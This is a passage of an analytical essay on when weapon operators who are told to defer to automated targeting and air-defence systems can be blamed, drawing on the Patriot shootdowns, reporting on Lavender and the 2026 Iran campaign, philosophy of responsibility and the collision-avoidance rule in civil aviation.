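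The Australian formula gives the most realistic account of how small the operator's share can be. If the designers set bad criteria and the trainers never covered false alarms, the operator has to make up for their mistakes in the last few seconds. The British and NATO formulas are compatible with this arrangement but do not describe it explicitly.

Britain's 2025 Strategic Defence Review set a target of 2027 for a "digital targeting web" linking sensors, decision-makers and weapons. Faster links will probably leave people less time for whatever involvement British policy requires of them.

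The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of weapon. Governments have been negotiating draft language on "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and are due to report to a review conference in November 2026. Decisions require consensus, so a few governments can block a stronger text. An agreement would bind states, but each armed force would still have to turn it into rules that an operator could rely on if she held fire.

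### From policy to practice

Some evidence suggests that the Pentagon does not consistently apply its own AI policies. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten military AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's tenets for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and the tenets come from a memo that lacks the force of a department instruction.

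The office that promotes these tenets had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Military Times that service members need to recognise when delegating a decision to a machine may be inappropriate. The staff shortage could make this harder to teach. The GAO surveyed development projects, so its findings are only indirect evidence of how crews behave.

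### Lavender

The most detailed recent account of deference comes from Israel's war in Gaza. It concerns intelligence officers who approved targets, whereas the Patriot crews were defending against what they took to be incoming missiles. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published *'Lavender'* in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, drawing on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said a system called Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants and marked up to 37,000 people early in the war.

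According to the officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names by hand about two weeks into the war. It approved sweeping use of Lavender's lists after finding that the system was right about 90% of the time. From then on, when Lavender marked someone, officers were to treat that much like an order and did not have to examine the intelligence behind it. They spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. One described the human role as a "stamp of approval".

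The Israeli military rejected this account in a statement to The Guardian. It said it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Both accounts could be partly true, because a force can require independent checks in writing but routinely leave no time for them. Outsiders cannot tell which account is closer to the truth without named witnesses or records of individual approvals.

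If the officers are right, they were required to defer to the system, but their time pressure was different from that of the Patriot crews. The army set the pace of approvals, and many of the people marked were at home when they were attacked. Spending five more minutes on a name would usually not have put the officer in immediate danger.

The officers' account also includes a reason to defer, which is that the army had checked a sample. But a 10% error rate across 37,000 names would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly marked, though Israel did not attack everyone on the list. An officer who knew the rate would have known that some of the day's approvals were probably wrong, but not which ones.

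### Iran and the Minab school

The United States used AI-supported targeting in its 2026 campaign against Iran. NOTUS cites reports that Claude, a language model made by the US company Anthropic, helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. That averages one attack every 86 seconds, but this rate does not measure how long anyone spent on a target, because many people can work in parallel and planners may prepare targets long before a campaign begins. Anthropic's chief executive maintains that the technology is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, according to NDTV.

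Early in the campaign, a US strike hit a girls' elementary school beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base in Minab, Iran, killing an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon announced an investigation. In June, NOTUS wrote that the school had been labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. Neither Bloomberg nor NOTUS reported a finding that anyone had deferred to an AI recommendation, and the reported error could have misled people working without AI.

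If the data was outdated, it would be harder to blame the person who approved the strike. An analyst who checked the target against the same records would have found no discrepancy, much as two Patriot batteries had agreed about the F/A-18, so a useful check needs an independent source. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation might help, for instance by comparing targets with public sites such as Google Maps and flagging anomalies for human review.

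Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their warning is consistent with what the Israeli officers described, but public evidence does not establish that the same thing happened in the Iran campaign.

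### Missing evidence on refusals

Judging whether operators are free to refuse requires data on how often they reject recommendations and what happens to them afterwards, which no armed force appears to publish. The officers who spoke about Lavender described haste and pressure to produce targets, but the published account includes no case of anyone being punished for rejecting a name. The American policies cover a whole department, while a rule to trust the system may exist only in a unit's classified procedures or in what an instructor tells a class.

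A recent US policy makes refusal harder, though it applies to officials who approve equipment rather than to weapon operators. On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the supply of counter-drone systems. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The department says the memo does not change the rules on using these systems in operations. A similar requirement for operators would discourage them from overriding a weapon even though they would still have the formal power to do so.

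Even a published rejection rate would be hard to interpret. Operators who accept 99% of a system's recommendations may be deferring to it, or the system may be right 99% of the time. The informative cases are those where the system was wrong and the operator had some sign of it. An investigator would need to know what the operator saw, how long she had to decide, and what she expected to happen to her if she held fire.

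## What makes an alternative reasonable enough to ground blame

A person is blameworthy for an act only if she had a reasonable alternative, because blaming an operator for firing, say, implies that she should have done something else. An alternative is reasonable if the person could take it, could be expected to know of it, and could fairly be asked to take it despite its burdens. Having one is necessary for blame but not sufficient, since an operator may have had a good alternative and still be blameless because what she did was just as good.

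Physical ability alone would be too low a standard. Almost any operator can keep her finger off a button, so by that standard her formal power to override would make her blameable no matter how her force had trained or threatened her. Philosophers developed more demanding standards in debates about hypothetical murderers and promise-breakers, and much of their reasoning applies to weapon crews.

### Frankfurt's case and Widerker's question

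Under the simplest standard, the principle of alternative possibilities, a person is blameworthy for an action only if they could have avoided it. Moya, a philosopher at the University of Valencia, argues that alternatives are necessary for blame but not for praise. In his view, whether someone could have done otherwise becomes pressing only if she should not have done what she did. So an operator who rightly fires on a missile can earn credit even if she could not have held fire.

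In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt published a counterexample to the principle. Otsuka's *El incompatibilismo y la evitabilidad de la culpa*, the Spanish translation of a 1998 paper, gives a version in which Jones kills Smith for selfish gain and on his own initiative. Unknown to Jones, Black is watching. If Jones had been about to decide against the killing, Black would have forced him to go through with it, perhaps by hypnosis or by manipulating his brain. Black never has to act. Jones could not have avoided killing Smith, yet he seems as blameworthy as he would have been if Black had not been there.

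David Widerker replied in 2000 by asking anyone who blames Jones "what, in your opinion, should he have done instead?" Capes (2024), in *The W-Defense Defended*, reconstructs the argument behind the question as follows. A person is blameworthy for an act only if it would have been reasonable to expect him not to do it. That expectation is not reasonable if he could not have avoided the act. So nobody is blameworthy for an act he could not have avoided.

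The premise about reasonable expectations is more useful than the conclusion for judging operators, because it also covers people who could have acted otherwise. Small children and people who are ignorant through no fault of their own often could have acted differently, but nobody could reasonably have expected them to. The same may be true of an operator who was physically able to hold fire.

Frankfurt rejected that premise. He held that Jones is blameworthy even though nobody could reasonably have expected him to avoid the act, because what made it unavoidable had no influence on him. Michael McKenna, who sides with Frankfurt, urges critics to look at what such a person did and why. Jones acted for selfish reasons, knew it was wrong, and was under no pressure. Capes answers that Jones is to blame for killing Smith on his own, which is slightly different from killing Smith. Jones could have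 avoided acting on his own, but Black would then have forced him to kill Smith anyway. Otsuka objects that this distinction may be too fine. Capes thinks Widerker's premises justify it, because it was reasonable to expect Jones not to act on his own but unreasonable to expect Smith to survive.

John Martin Fischer, another critic, attacks the other premise, which seems to depend on the maxim that "ought" implies "can". Capes agrees that it does and defends the maxim with an example. Two people on a beach see a child drowning, but one of them is recovering from open-heart surgery. Only the healthy one can be expected to swim out, and the obvious reason is that only she can save the child. Likewise, nobody can demand that a crew with a broken radio call headquarters.

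### Avoidable blame and fair opportunity

Otsuka accepts that Frankfurt's case refutes the principle of alternative possibilities and proposes a principle of avoidable blame instead. Under this principle, a person is blameworthy for an act only if she could have behaved in some way for which she would have been entirely blameless. In *A Rejoinder to Fischer and Tognazzini*, Otsuka (2010) stresses that she need not have been able to avoid that type of act. In Frankfurt's case, Jones could have started to change his mind about killing Smith. Black would then have forced him to do it, and Jones would have been blameless.

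According to Otsuka, a person is entirely blameless if she takes the least bad of the options she knows of, given the facts as she knows them. So nobody can, through no fault of her own, face a situation in which she is to blame whatever she does. An operator who must risk either killing two allied airmen or losing a barracks may feel terrible either way, but she is not to blame if she picks the less bad option. Otsuka adds that indignation is out of place if behaving better would have required a sacrifice beyond what duty requires. He concedes that his positive case for the principle needs further development.

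The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart reached a similar condition by asking when punishment is fair. In 1961 he wrote that the people we punish should have had the normal capacities to obey the law and "a fair opportunity to exercise these capacities". Brink and Nelkin (2013), in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, extend this idea to moral blame. They hold that a responsible person needs both normative competence, the ability to recognise reasons and act on them, and situational control, which means that outside pressures leave her a fair chance to use that ability. Severe mental illness can destroy competence. A person who drives a getaway car because a robber has threatened her family is fully competent but lacks situational control.

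Weapon crews are normally competent adults, so their excuses will mostly concern their situation. Brink and Nelkin allow that competence and situation may interact. Adolescents resist peer pressure less well than adults, so the same pressure may excuse an adolescent but not an adult. By the same reasoning, a rule to trust the system might excuse a novice but not a veteran who has seen many false tracks.

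Brink and Nelkin also use fair opportunity to explain why it is wrong to convict people who did everything in their power to obey the law. They compare this to punishing someone under a law passed after the act. A force that trains crews to trust a computer and then punishes a crew member for trusting it is unfair in nearly the same way.

Husak (2025), in *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?*, objects that Brink's version of the theory cannot explain why ignorance of wrongdoing matters to blame. A competent person under no pressure may still not know that she is doing wrong. Whether or not Brink can answer this objection, assessing an operator's knowledge separately is safer than assuming that competence covers it.

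### Four tests of a reasonable alternative

When a critic says the operator should have done something else, four tests help to decide whether that alternative was reasonable. The first is whether she could have done it with the controls and time she had. The second is whether she knew of it or could be expected to. The third is whether, judging by what she could know, it would probably have reduced the harm. The fourth is whether others could fairly ask her to accept the burden it would have placed on her, given what was at stake.

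A single option has to pass every test. A critic cannot justify blame by citing one option that was possible but useless and another that would have worked but that nobody had told the person blamed about.

The knowledge test applies more widely than Otsuka's claim. He holds that people who inflict pain out of malice are blameworthy only if they knew, or ought to have known, that they could behave better, but he does not commit himself to this as a general claim about blame. Widerker's premise about reasonable expectations supports the test better, because it makes little sense to expect someone to take an option that she had no way of knowing about.

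The benefit test has to exclude hindsight. Otherwise, holding fire would pass whenever a crew shot down a friendly aircraft, because it would have saved the aircraft. The test is whether the operator's own evidence, including any she could have got by checking, favoured the option.

Whether an alternative was reasonable enough can be a matter of degree. Brink and Nelkin treat duress as an excuse that can be partial, and time pressure and poor training seem to work the same way. An operator who had just enough time to check may deserve some blame for not checking, but less than one who had ten minutes.

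The four channels of mandated deference each make a different test harder to pass.

| Channel | Test it mainly affects | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Launch by default | Possibility | She has to find and use the right control before the weapon fires |
| Training | Knowledge | She has never practised on a false track and does not recognise one |
| Written rules | Benefit | The rule gives her reason to think that her doubts are usually mistaken |
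| Sanctions and career incentives | Cost | Holding fire may cost her a post, a promotion or a court-martial |

The effects overlap. A binding written rule also makes overriding riskier for the operator, because overriding becomes disobedience. A default launch can also affect what operators know. The tactical director in the F/A-18 shootdown reportedly did not realise that readying a launcher would fire it.

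Training can also affect whether an operator could have acted otherwise, if years of drill have made a response almost automatic. Brink and Nelkin hold that people are responsible for failing to use an ability they have, but they set a demanding standard for having it. They discuss an agoraphobic who would leave the house only if it were on fire. Being able to leave in that extreme case does not make the person responsible for staying in on ordinary days. By the same standard, an operator is to blame for firing only if she was able to respond to the kind of warning signs that a real console gives. It would not be enough to show that she would have held fire if she had known her brother was in the aircraft.

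### Options short of refusing outright

Permanently refusing to engage is the most drastic alternative and often the hardest to defend. Suppose a track is either a missile that will certainly kill 20 people unless the crew fires, or a friendly aircraft carrying two people. Suppose also that firing would certainly stop the missile. Refusing lowers expected deaths only if the track is more than ten times as likely to be an aircraft as a missile. Few operators who merely suspect an error could be that confident.

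An operator needs much less confidence that a track is friendly to justify a short delay than to justify refusing to fire. Suppose that waiting five seconds cuts the chance of stopping a missile from 100% to 95%. If the track is a missile, the delay adds one expected death. Suppose also that a friendly aircraft has an even chance of revealing itself during the wait, and that the crew fires if it does not. If the track is an aircraft, the delay then saves one expected life. On these invented numbers, waiting is worthwhile whenever the track is more likely to be an aircraft than a missile. An inquiry that considers only a flat refusal may therefore excuse an operator who could reasonably have waited.

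An operator may have several moderate options. She can hold fire briefly while she watches the track or checks its speed, as Alpha Battery's officers reportedly did in 2003. This helps only if she has time and her display shows new information. She can also ask another unit or headquarters for confirmation, which helps only if they answer in time and have independent information.

She can also ask to switch the weapon to a mode that waits for her approval. This is rarely practical once a missile seems to be approaching, and her commander often chooses the mode. But asking before a shift begins takes little effort and can prevent a default launch.

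An operator can report her doubts about the system long before any engagement. *Free Will and Moral Responsibility* defends the thesis that a person is morally responsible for something only if there was "some occasion" on which they could have acted otherwise. That occasion need not be the moment of the act. Otsuka discusses a driver who cannot stop before a crossing full of schoolchildren because he chose to speed. His inability to stop does not excuse him if he is to blame for speeding. Likewise, having only ten seconds on the night of an engagement might not excuse an operator who had seen false tracks for weeks and told nobody.

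An operator's earlier options have to pass the same tests. She must have had some reason for doubt at the time, and somebody must have been likely to act on her report. The daily reports of false tracks in 2003 had no visible effect on the rules of engagement. If operators know that their superiors ignore such reports, it is harder to argue that one more would probably have reduced the harm. She may still have had a duty to try, but her failure to do so would be a small part of the explanation for the deaths.

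### The Tornado crew's alternatives

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, according to the British Board of Inquiry, or less than ten seconds, according to Hawley. They had already taken one precaution by querying the track's IFF, and the lack of a reply seemed to confirm that the track was a missile.

Waiting is the strongest candidate for a reasonable alternative. The Board found that the system would probably have reclassified the track when the Tornado changed course. If the crew had a minute to decide, they could have waited for at least part of it, but they could hardly have waited if they had only ten seconds. They must have known that they could delay, at least if the system was waiting for their approval. But as far as is known, their training had not taught them what a false alarm looked like or that the system might correct a classification.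 On their evidence, waiting would have let a missile get closer for no clear benefit. Waiting therefore probably fails the benefit test when judged by what the crew knew, though it passes easily with hindsight.

The danger of waiting also makes it harder to blame the crew. They believed that the missile was aimed at their own battery, so as far as they knew, waiting could have killed them and their comrades. Armed forces ask soldiers to risk death, sometimes to spare people on their own side, but it is harder to ask this of soldiers who have no specific reason to think that holding fire would spare anyone.

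The crew could also have asked battalion headquarters for confirmation, but only by relayed radio. A minute might have been long enough to call, but perhaps not to get a useful answer. It is unclear whether headquarters had information that would have helped, or whether the crew had reason to think it did.

The option of changing the battery's mode does little to justify blaming the crew, whichever mode it was in. If the crew had to approve the launch, they could already refuse it, and a change of mode would have given them no more than that. If the launch was automatic, they would have needed a reason to distrust that setting before the track appeared.

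The earlier options are weak too. No public evidence indicates that this crew had seen false tracks and failed to report them. The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1 of IFF, but the Tornado would probably not have answered in that mode either if its equipment had lost power, as the Board thought most likely. It is also not known whether loading the codes was the operators' job.

So the crew probably had no reasonable alternative, mainly because of what they did not know. This conclusion is fairly secure if they had ten seconds, but less so if they had a minute, because they could then have waited briefly, and one clue on the display could have been enough to justify waiting. The case for blame would be much stronger if a record emerged showing that someone in the van had remarked on the track's speed or course. The same act would have been harder to excuse ten days later, when crews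 had learned that the computer could mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile.

### An operator who would have fired anyway

Suppose two operators, on different nights, face the same misclassified friendly aircraft under the same rule to trust the system. Neither can save the aircraft, because an officer would launch the missile himself if the operator hesitated, but neither operator knows this. The reluctant operator notices that the track is slow and wants to wait, but fires because of the rule. The eager operator wants a kill, never looks at the speed, and would have fired without the rule.

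A mandate may seem to excuse only those who acted because of it, and Frankfurt's reasoning about Jones supports this. The rule and the officer influenced the eager operator no more than Black influenced Jones, so it seems she cannot use them as an excuse.

But the reasonable-alternatives condition concerns a person's options, which her motives do not change. If holding fire would have been useless or demanded too much of the reluctant operator, the same is true of the eager one, who had the same console, the same rule and the same officer behind her. Anyone who says the eager operator should have saved the aircraft has to answer Widerker's question of what she should have done instead, and there is no good answer.

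The best reply is to blame the operator for her recklessness rather than for the loss of the aircraft, which she in particular could not have prevented. She could easily have looked at the speed, she knew how to do it, and no rule forbade it. Following Capes, one can also say that she could have avoided firing out of sheer eagerness, even if she could not have prevented the launch.

Otsuka's principle allows a harsher verdict. He counts motives among the things that make conduct better or worse, and says that Jones could have killed Smith from a nobler motive. The eager operator could have done as her colleague did: looked, taken the doubt seriously and fired because she saw no better option. Because she could have performed the same type of act blamelessly, the principle leaves room to blame her for the shootdown itself. Capes's narrower verdict seems fairer for an inquiry, because a more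 conscientious operator would have made no difference to the people in the aircraft.

Having known about the officer would not help the eager operator's case. Harrison (2004), in *Moral Responsability and the Principle of Avoidable Blame*, argues that a person in a Frankfurt case can fully understand her situation and still be responsible. He also describes Keith Wyma's "principle of possibly passing the buck", which holds that a person is responsible for an act only if she failed to do something else that would have relieved her of responsibility for it. An operator who knew that the officer would take over could have hesitated and left the launch to him.

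People may think badly of the eager operator even where nobody can hold her accountable for the deaths. Brink and Nelkin, drawing on the philosopher Gary Watson, distinguish judging that an act reflects someone's ill will from holding her accountable for it. Hard feelings can be fitting even when a person had no opportunity to do otherwise, but the kind of resentment that supports punishment is not fitting in that case.

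The mandate therefore protects both operators from blame for not overriding, but not for anything else they did or failed to do. It may protect the eager operator even less if no officer is standing by. If the rule makes an exception for positive proof of error, and the speed reading would have ruled out a missile, then checking it would have given her a reasonable alternative, and she would be to blame for the shootdown. An inquiry would struggle to tell the two operators apart, since both fired and both can cite the rule. A log of which displays each of them opened would help.

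### Measuring the operator's share of the outcome

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose measuring the human's causal share in what a system does as a number between 0 and 1. They distinguish this causal responsibility from role responsibility, meaning the duties someone has been assigned. An operator can have full role responsibility for a weapon but almost no causal responsibility for what it hits.

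The model uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is. If an outcome X has possible values x with probabilities p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A certain outcome has an entropy of 0, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1. Let Z be what the whole system does, for example fire or not fire. The operator's responsibility is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

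Here Y₁ to Yₘ are the machine's measurements, Yₐ is its analysis and Yₛ is the action it selects. The numerator is the uncertainty about the outcome Z that remains after learning all of these, so the formula gives the fraction of the total uncertainty about Z that the machine's part in the process does not resolve. For a weapon that classifies each track and leaves the final choice to the operator, it simplifies to H(Z | Y) / H(Z), where Y is the machine's classification.

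Suppose that a system classifies 20 of every 100 tracks as targets, and that the operator always accepts its classification. The crew fires on 20% of tracks, so

H(Z) = −0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8 ≈ 0.72 bits

Anyone who knows the classification also knows whether the crew will fire, so H(Z | Y) = 0 and her responsibility is 0 / 0.72 = 0. If she refused a quarter of the recommendations and never fired without one, the crew would fire on 15% of tracks and her responsibility would rise to about 0.27.

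Douer and Meyer applied the model to an idealised weapon whose operator can always overrule the machine and uses all her information rationally. Her share depended mostly on how well she and the machine could each distinguish targets from other objects. When the machine's sensitivity was more than twice hers, her share fell below 20%, and at more than three times it was close to zero. When the two were equally good, it was between 40% and 60%, and when they were equally poor, between 60% and 80%. These figures assume that the operator and the machine's designers give similar weight to the different kinds of mistake. When their priorities were very different, an operator with a much better machine relied on it less, and her share rose to between 40% and 50%.

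Giving an operator the last word therefore does not guarantee that she has much influence. Because the model ignores time, it gives the same score to an operator who has to approve each engagement and to one who has to stop it. That is a serious limitation for air defence, where a default launch matters because there is so little time to stop it. The model also assumes that the system's behaviour is stable over time, and applying it to weapons assumes that the operator knows how good the machine is, which the Patriot crews of 2003 did not know.

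A causal measure cannot determine who is to blame, even if its assumptions hold. The score is an average over many tracks, while blame usually concerns one. It also does not distinguish good judgment from bad. An operator who refused a quarter of recommendations at random would score the same 0.27 as one who refused a quarter after careful checks. An operator who did the opposite of every recommendation would score zero, even though she reversed every decision, because her actions could be perfectly predicted from the machine's recommendations.

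Most importantly, the formula measures what operators do, not what they could reasonably have done. Eager and reluctant operators both score zero if they always accept. So does a lazy operator who has a minute for each track, a second source of information and a commander who welcomes questions. She chooses to add nothing to the outcome, and she may be to blame for that choice. But an operator with a high score may have relied on excellent evidence of her own and made an honest mistake.

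The model is more useful for finding out why an operator's share is low. If she sees only what the machine shows her and the machine is far better at telling targets apart, her doubts would rarely improve on its classification, so overriding it would usually fail the benefit test. If she has independent evidence and still accepts every classification, an inquiry has to find out whether her training, orders or indifference stopped her from using that evidence.

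## When a rule to defer is justified

If operators' doubts about the machine are usually mistaken, letting operators act on them can lead to deaths, because a missile may get through each time a crew overrides a correct recommendation. A commander who expects overrides to kill more people than they save has a good reason to forbid them. A force can at least try to estimate the quantities that determine whether that expectation is right.

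### An invented battery

The numbers in this example are invented. Let p be the fraction of the targets a system recommends engaging that are friendly aircraft, each with two people aboard. The rest are enemy missiles. Crews who are free to override the system stop 60% of the mistaken engagements, but they also cancel 5% of the correct ones. Each missile they let through this way kills 0.5 people on average, because many missiles land where there are no people.

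Per recommendation, overriding saves 0.6 × 2 × p = 1.2p lives and costs 0.05 × 0.5 × (1 − p) = 0.025(1 − p) lives. It saves lives on balance only if

1.2p > 0.025(1 − p)

which is true when p is above about 2%.

| Per 1,000 recommendations | p = 1% | p = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly aircraft among them | 10 | 400 |
| Friendly aircraft that overrides save | 6 | 240 |
| Lives saved | 12 | 480 |
| Correct engagements that crews cancel | 49.5 | 30 |
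| Lives lost | about 25 | 15 |
| Net effect of overriding | about 13 lives lost | 465 lives saved |

Banning operators from overriding the weapon saves lives if the weapon is wrong 1% of the time, because about nine in ten overrides are then mistakes, but the same ban would lead to many more deaths if the weapon were wrong 40% of the time.

The same computer can produce both values of p. Suppose it mistakes one friendly flight in 5,000 for a missile, and friendly aircraft make 50,000 flights during a war. It will recommend firing on about ten of them. If the enemy fires 990 missiles, p is 1%, but if the enemy fires only 15, p is 40%. A rule that is right for the heavy missile attack it was written for can therefore be badly wrong when the enemy fires few missiles and many friendly aircraft are flying.

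By the Defense Science Board's count of missiles and sorties, Iraq in 2003 was much closer to the second kind of war. There, 18% of Patriot engagements hit friendly aircraft. That is only a rough estimate of p, because there were just eleven engagements and the figure leaves out any recommendations that crews declined. But if p was 18% and the other invented numbers held, crews would have needed to stop only about 6% of mistaken engagements for overriding to save lives.

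The best argument for a ban in those conditions is that missiles can kill many people at once. If every missile that got through killed 28 people, as the Scud at Dhahran did, overriding would save lives only if p was above 54%. At p = 18%, overriding would save lives if missiles that got through killed fewer than about five people on average.

The result also depends on the crews' skill, which the force can partly control. If better training let crews stop 80% of mistaken engagements and cancel only 1% of correct ones, the break-even point would fall to about 0.3%, and overriding would save lives even at p = 1%. Crews who have learned never to question the system will override badly if they ever do, which makes a ban look wise. A force that could have trained its crews better cannot fully justify a ban by citing their poor judgment, but a commander who has to fight next week with the crews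 he has may still be right to impose one.

### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed a general account of when people should let someone else's directive replace their own judgment. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks how subjecting one's will to another's could be justified. He calls his answer the service conception because, on this view, authorities exist to help people do what they already have reason to do.

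The main test is his "normal justification thesis". As *The Service Conception* restates it, a person must conform better to the reasons that already apply to her if she intends to be guided by the command than if she does not. An operator already has reasons to protect her base and to avoid killing people on her own side. The ban on overriding helps her act on those reasons when p = 1%, so it passes the test, but it fails when p = 40%.

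The authority here is the commander who issued the rule, since a computer's classification does not oblige anyone to do anything. Raz's test compares the rule with a particular person's judgment, so the same rule could have authority over a novice but not over a veteran who can recognise a false track. If the rule does have authority over an operator, she should not reconsider it whenever she has a doubt, because that would bring back the mistakes the rule was meant to prevent.

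Raz adds an independence condition, which limits authority to matters where getting the answer right is more important than deciding for oneself (discussed in Placani, *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*). Air defence seems to meet this condition, since the people in the aircraft and on the ground care far more about whether the crew is right than about who decided. Someone who thinks a human must personally judge every killing would disagree, and would reject a mandate to defer even if it saved lives.

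### A good rule that an operator should break

Even when p is 1%, some tracks are very likely to be friendly. Let q be the probability that a particular track is a friendly aircraft, given everything the operator can see. Using the invented figures, firing leads to 2q expected deaths and holding fire leads to 0.5(1 − q), so she should hold fire if q is above 20%.

Suppose the operator's screen shows the object turning and climbing away. Six in ten misclassified aircraft do this, but only one in a thousand missiles does. Among 1,000 recommendations, about six aircraft and one missile will look like this, so q is about 86%. If she clearly sees such a track, she should hold fire, even though her commander was right to forbid overriding.

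The commander could write an exception for climbing tracks, but that might make things worse. Alexander (1991), in *The Gap*, points out that people may misapply an exception so often that the rule works better without it. Crews who are tired or frightened might see a climb in any unsteady track. What a person has reason to do can then differ from what a rule-maker has reason to demand of her. Schauer (2005), in *Imposing Rules*, similarly argues that the morality of imposing a rule differs from the morality of following it more than people commonly appreciate. Alexander and Emily Sherwin returned to this gap in *The Rule of Rules* (2001). *The Unruliness of Rules* (Alces 2003), a review of the book, says they trace the gap to the use of rules to settle moral disagreements authoritatively. A rule can do that only if it replaces the reasons behind it, and it will sometimes give the wrong answer.

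The operator must also allow for her own mistakes. If crews wrongly see a climb in one missile out of 20, about 50 missiles per 1,000 recommendations will seem to be climbing away, along with the six aircraft. An apparent climb then raises q only to about 11%, so she should fire. She is right to break the rule only if she has good reason to think her reading is more reliable than that.

A softer rule might require crews to trust the system unless they have positive proof of an error. Schauer favours rules of this general kind, which can be overridden only by sufficiently strong reasons. Alexander replies that they don't remove the gap. If positive proof means 95% certainty that a track is friendly, the rule still requires the operator to fire on tracks with a q between 20% and 95%, even though she has better reason to hold fire.

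The gap also makes punishment difficult. Alexander thinks it can be right to punish people who break a good rule for good reasons, because leniency would encourage others to break it when they wrongly think their reasons are good. Schauer's solution, as Alexander describes it, is to punish only breaches that officials judge unjustified. Alexander objects that this may encourage too many mistaken breaches. It would also punish people for honest mistakes, which he finds uncomfortably close to punishment without fault.

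Officials could instead keep a strict rule but privately decide not to punish justified breaches, a possibility Alexander also considers. This would protect an operator afterwards but would not affect her decision at the console, because she would still expect to be punished. He also mentions myths about the law's authority, which make people more inclined to obey than they have reason to be. Training Patriot crews to trust the system "without question" could have a similar effect. Crews who had fully absorbed this training would not have noticed when they should break the rule.

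Soldiers may have another reason to obey because they have sworn to. *The Questions of Authority* (Schauer 1992) asks whether officials who take an oath have a stronger duty to obey the law than ordinary citizens, since they have actually consented to it. Schauer excludes conscripts and gives no firm answer. A volunteer's oath might decide the matter when q is close to 20%, but it could hardly justify firing on a track that is 86% likely to be friendly.

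### The rule that pilots follow the computer

Civil aviation has a mandate to defer that is widely accepted as right. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system (TCAS or ACAS) that tracks the transponders of nearby aircraft. If two aircraft are on course to collide, each aircraft's system gives its crew a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The two systems coordinate so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

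On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* lists 69 people aboard the airliner and two aboard the cargo aircraft, all of whom died. The Boeing's crew had followed an advisory from their collision-avoidance system to descend. The Tupolev's crew received an advisory to climb, but an air traffic controller had told them to descend, and they obeyed the controller.

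The Tupolev's crew had no clear rule to follow. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that German investigators found the international regulations on responding to advisories ambiguous, and that national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently. The investigators also strongly criticised Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets these procedures, had already circulated training objectives in 1997 under which pilots were to follow the advisory if it conflicted with a controller's instruction.

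In November 2003 ICAO amended its procedures to require crews to comply immediately with advisories, even against a controller's instructions, as Flight Safety Foundation (2004) reported. The rule does not apply when complying "would jeopardise the safety of the airplane", according to *ACAS* (2013), a guide for controllers. Once a pilot reports following an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot returns to the earlier clearance.

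Pilots have good reasons to defer to this system. The controller's radar updates more slowly and less accurately, especially when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast, according to FlightGlobal. The system also coordinates its advisories between aircraft, so a pilot who descends against one may fly into the path of another aircraft whose crew is correctly following its own.

Two incidents illustrate the difference compliance can make. *Follow the RA!* (2002), a bulletin from the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, describes a Boeing 737 pilot who ignored an advisory to climb and followed the controller's instruction to descend. He crossed the path of another aircraft, which was also descending, less than a nautical mile away. Following the advisory would have separated them vertically by 600 feet. In a later case from Eurocontrol (2007), a controller told the crew of another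 737 to climb when their advisory was to descend. They and the crew of the other aircraft followed their advisories, and the two aircraft passed 1,080 feet apart vertically. These examples were chosen for training, so they do not show how often advisories are wrong.

### What is different about weapons

A false collision warning usually does little harm. In the first Eurocontrol case, each aircraft would have had to move about 300 feet, and a needless climb of that size rarely hurts anyone, but a false engagement recommendation can kill everyone aboard an aircraft. Deferring to a weapon is therefore justified only if its rate of false alarms is much lower than a collision warning system's, or if hesitation is much more dangerous.

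Unlike an airliner's collision-avoidance system, a weapon has an adversary who wants it to fail. An enemy who knows that crews must fire on anything resembling a missile can send decoys to use up their interceptors, or try to make them shoot at their own side. The enemy can also change tactics after the force has tested the system, so a rule that was once justified may stop being justified even if the software stays the same. The errors of 2003 do not seem to have required enemy deception, so this danger would add to the risk of ordinary errors.

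Crews and commanders also have less evidence of how reliable a weapon is than civil aviation has for its systems. Daily flights and public accident reports provide steady evidence in aviation, while air-defence batteries rarely fight and their test results are often secret. Under Raz's knowability condition, which Placani criticises, people are justified in following an authority only if they can form reliable beliefs that it is legitimate. If the condition is sound, an operator who is told to trust the system, but given no evidence for that rule, may not be justified in following it even if it does save lives. The condition seems too demanding for someone with ten seconds to act, but it is much more reasonable for the commander who writes the rule and has months to ask for test results.

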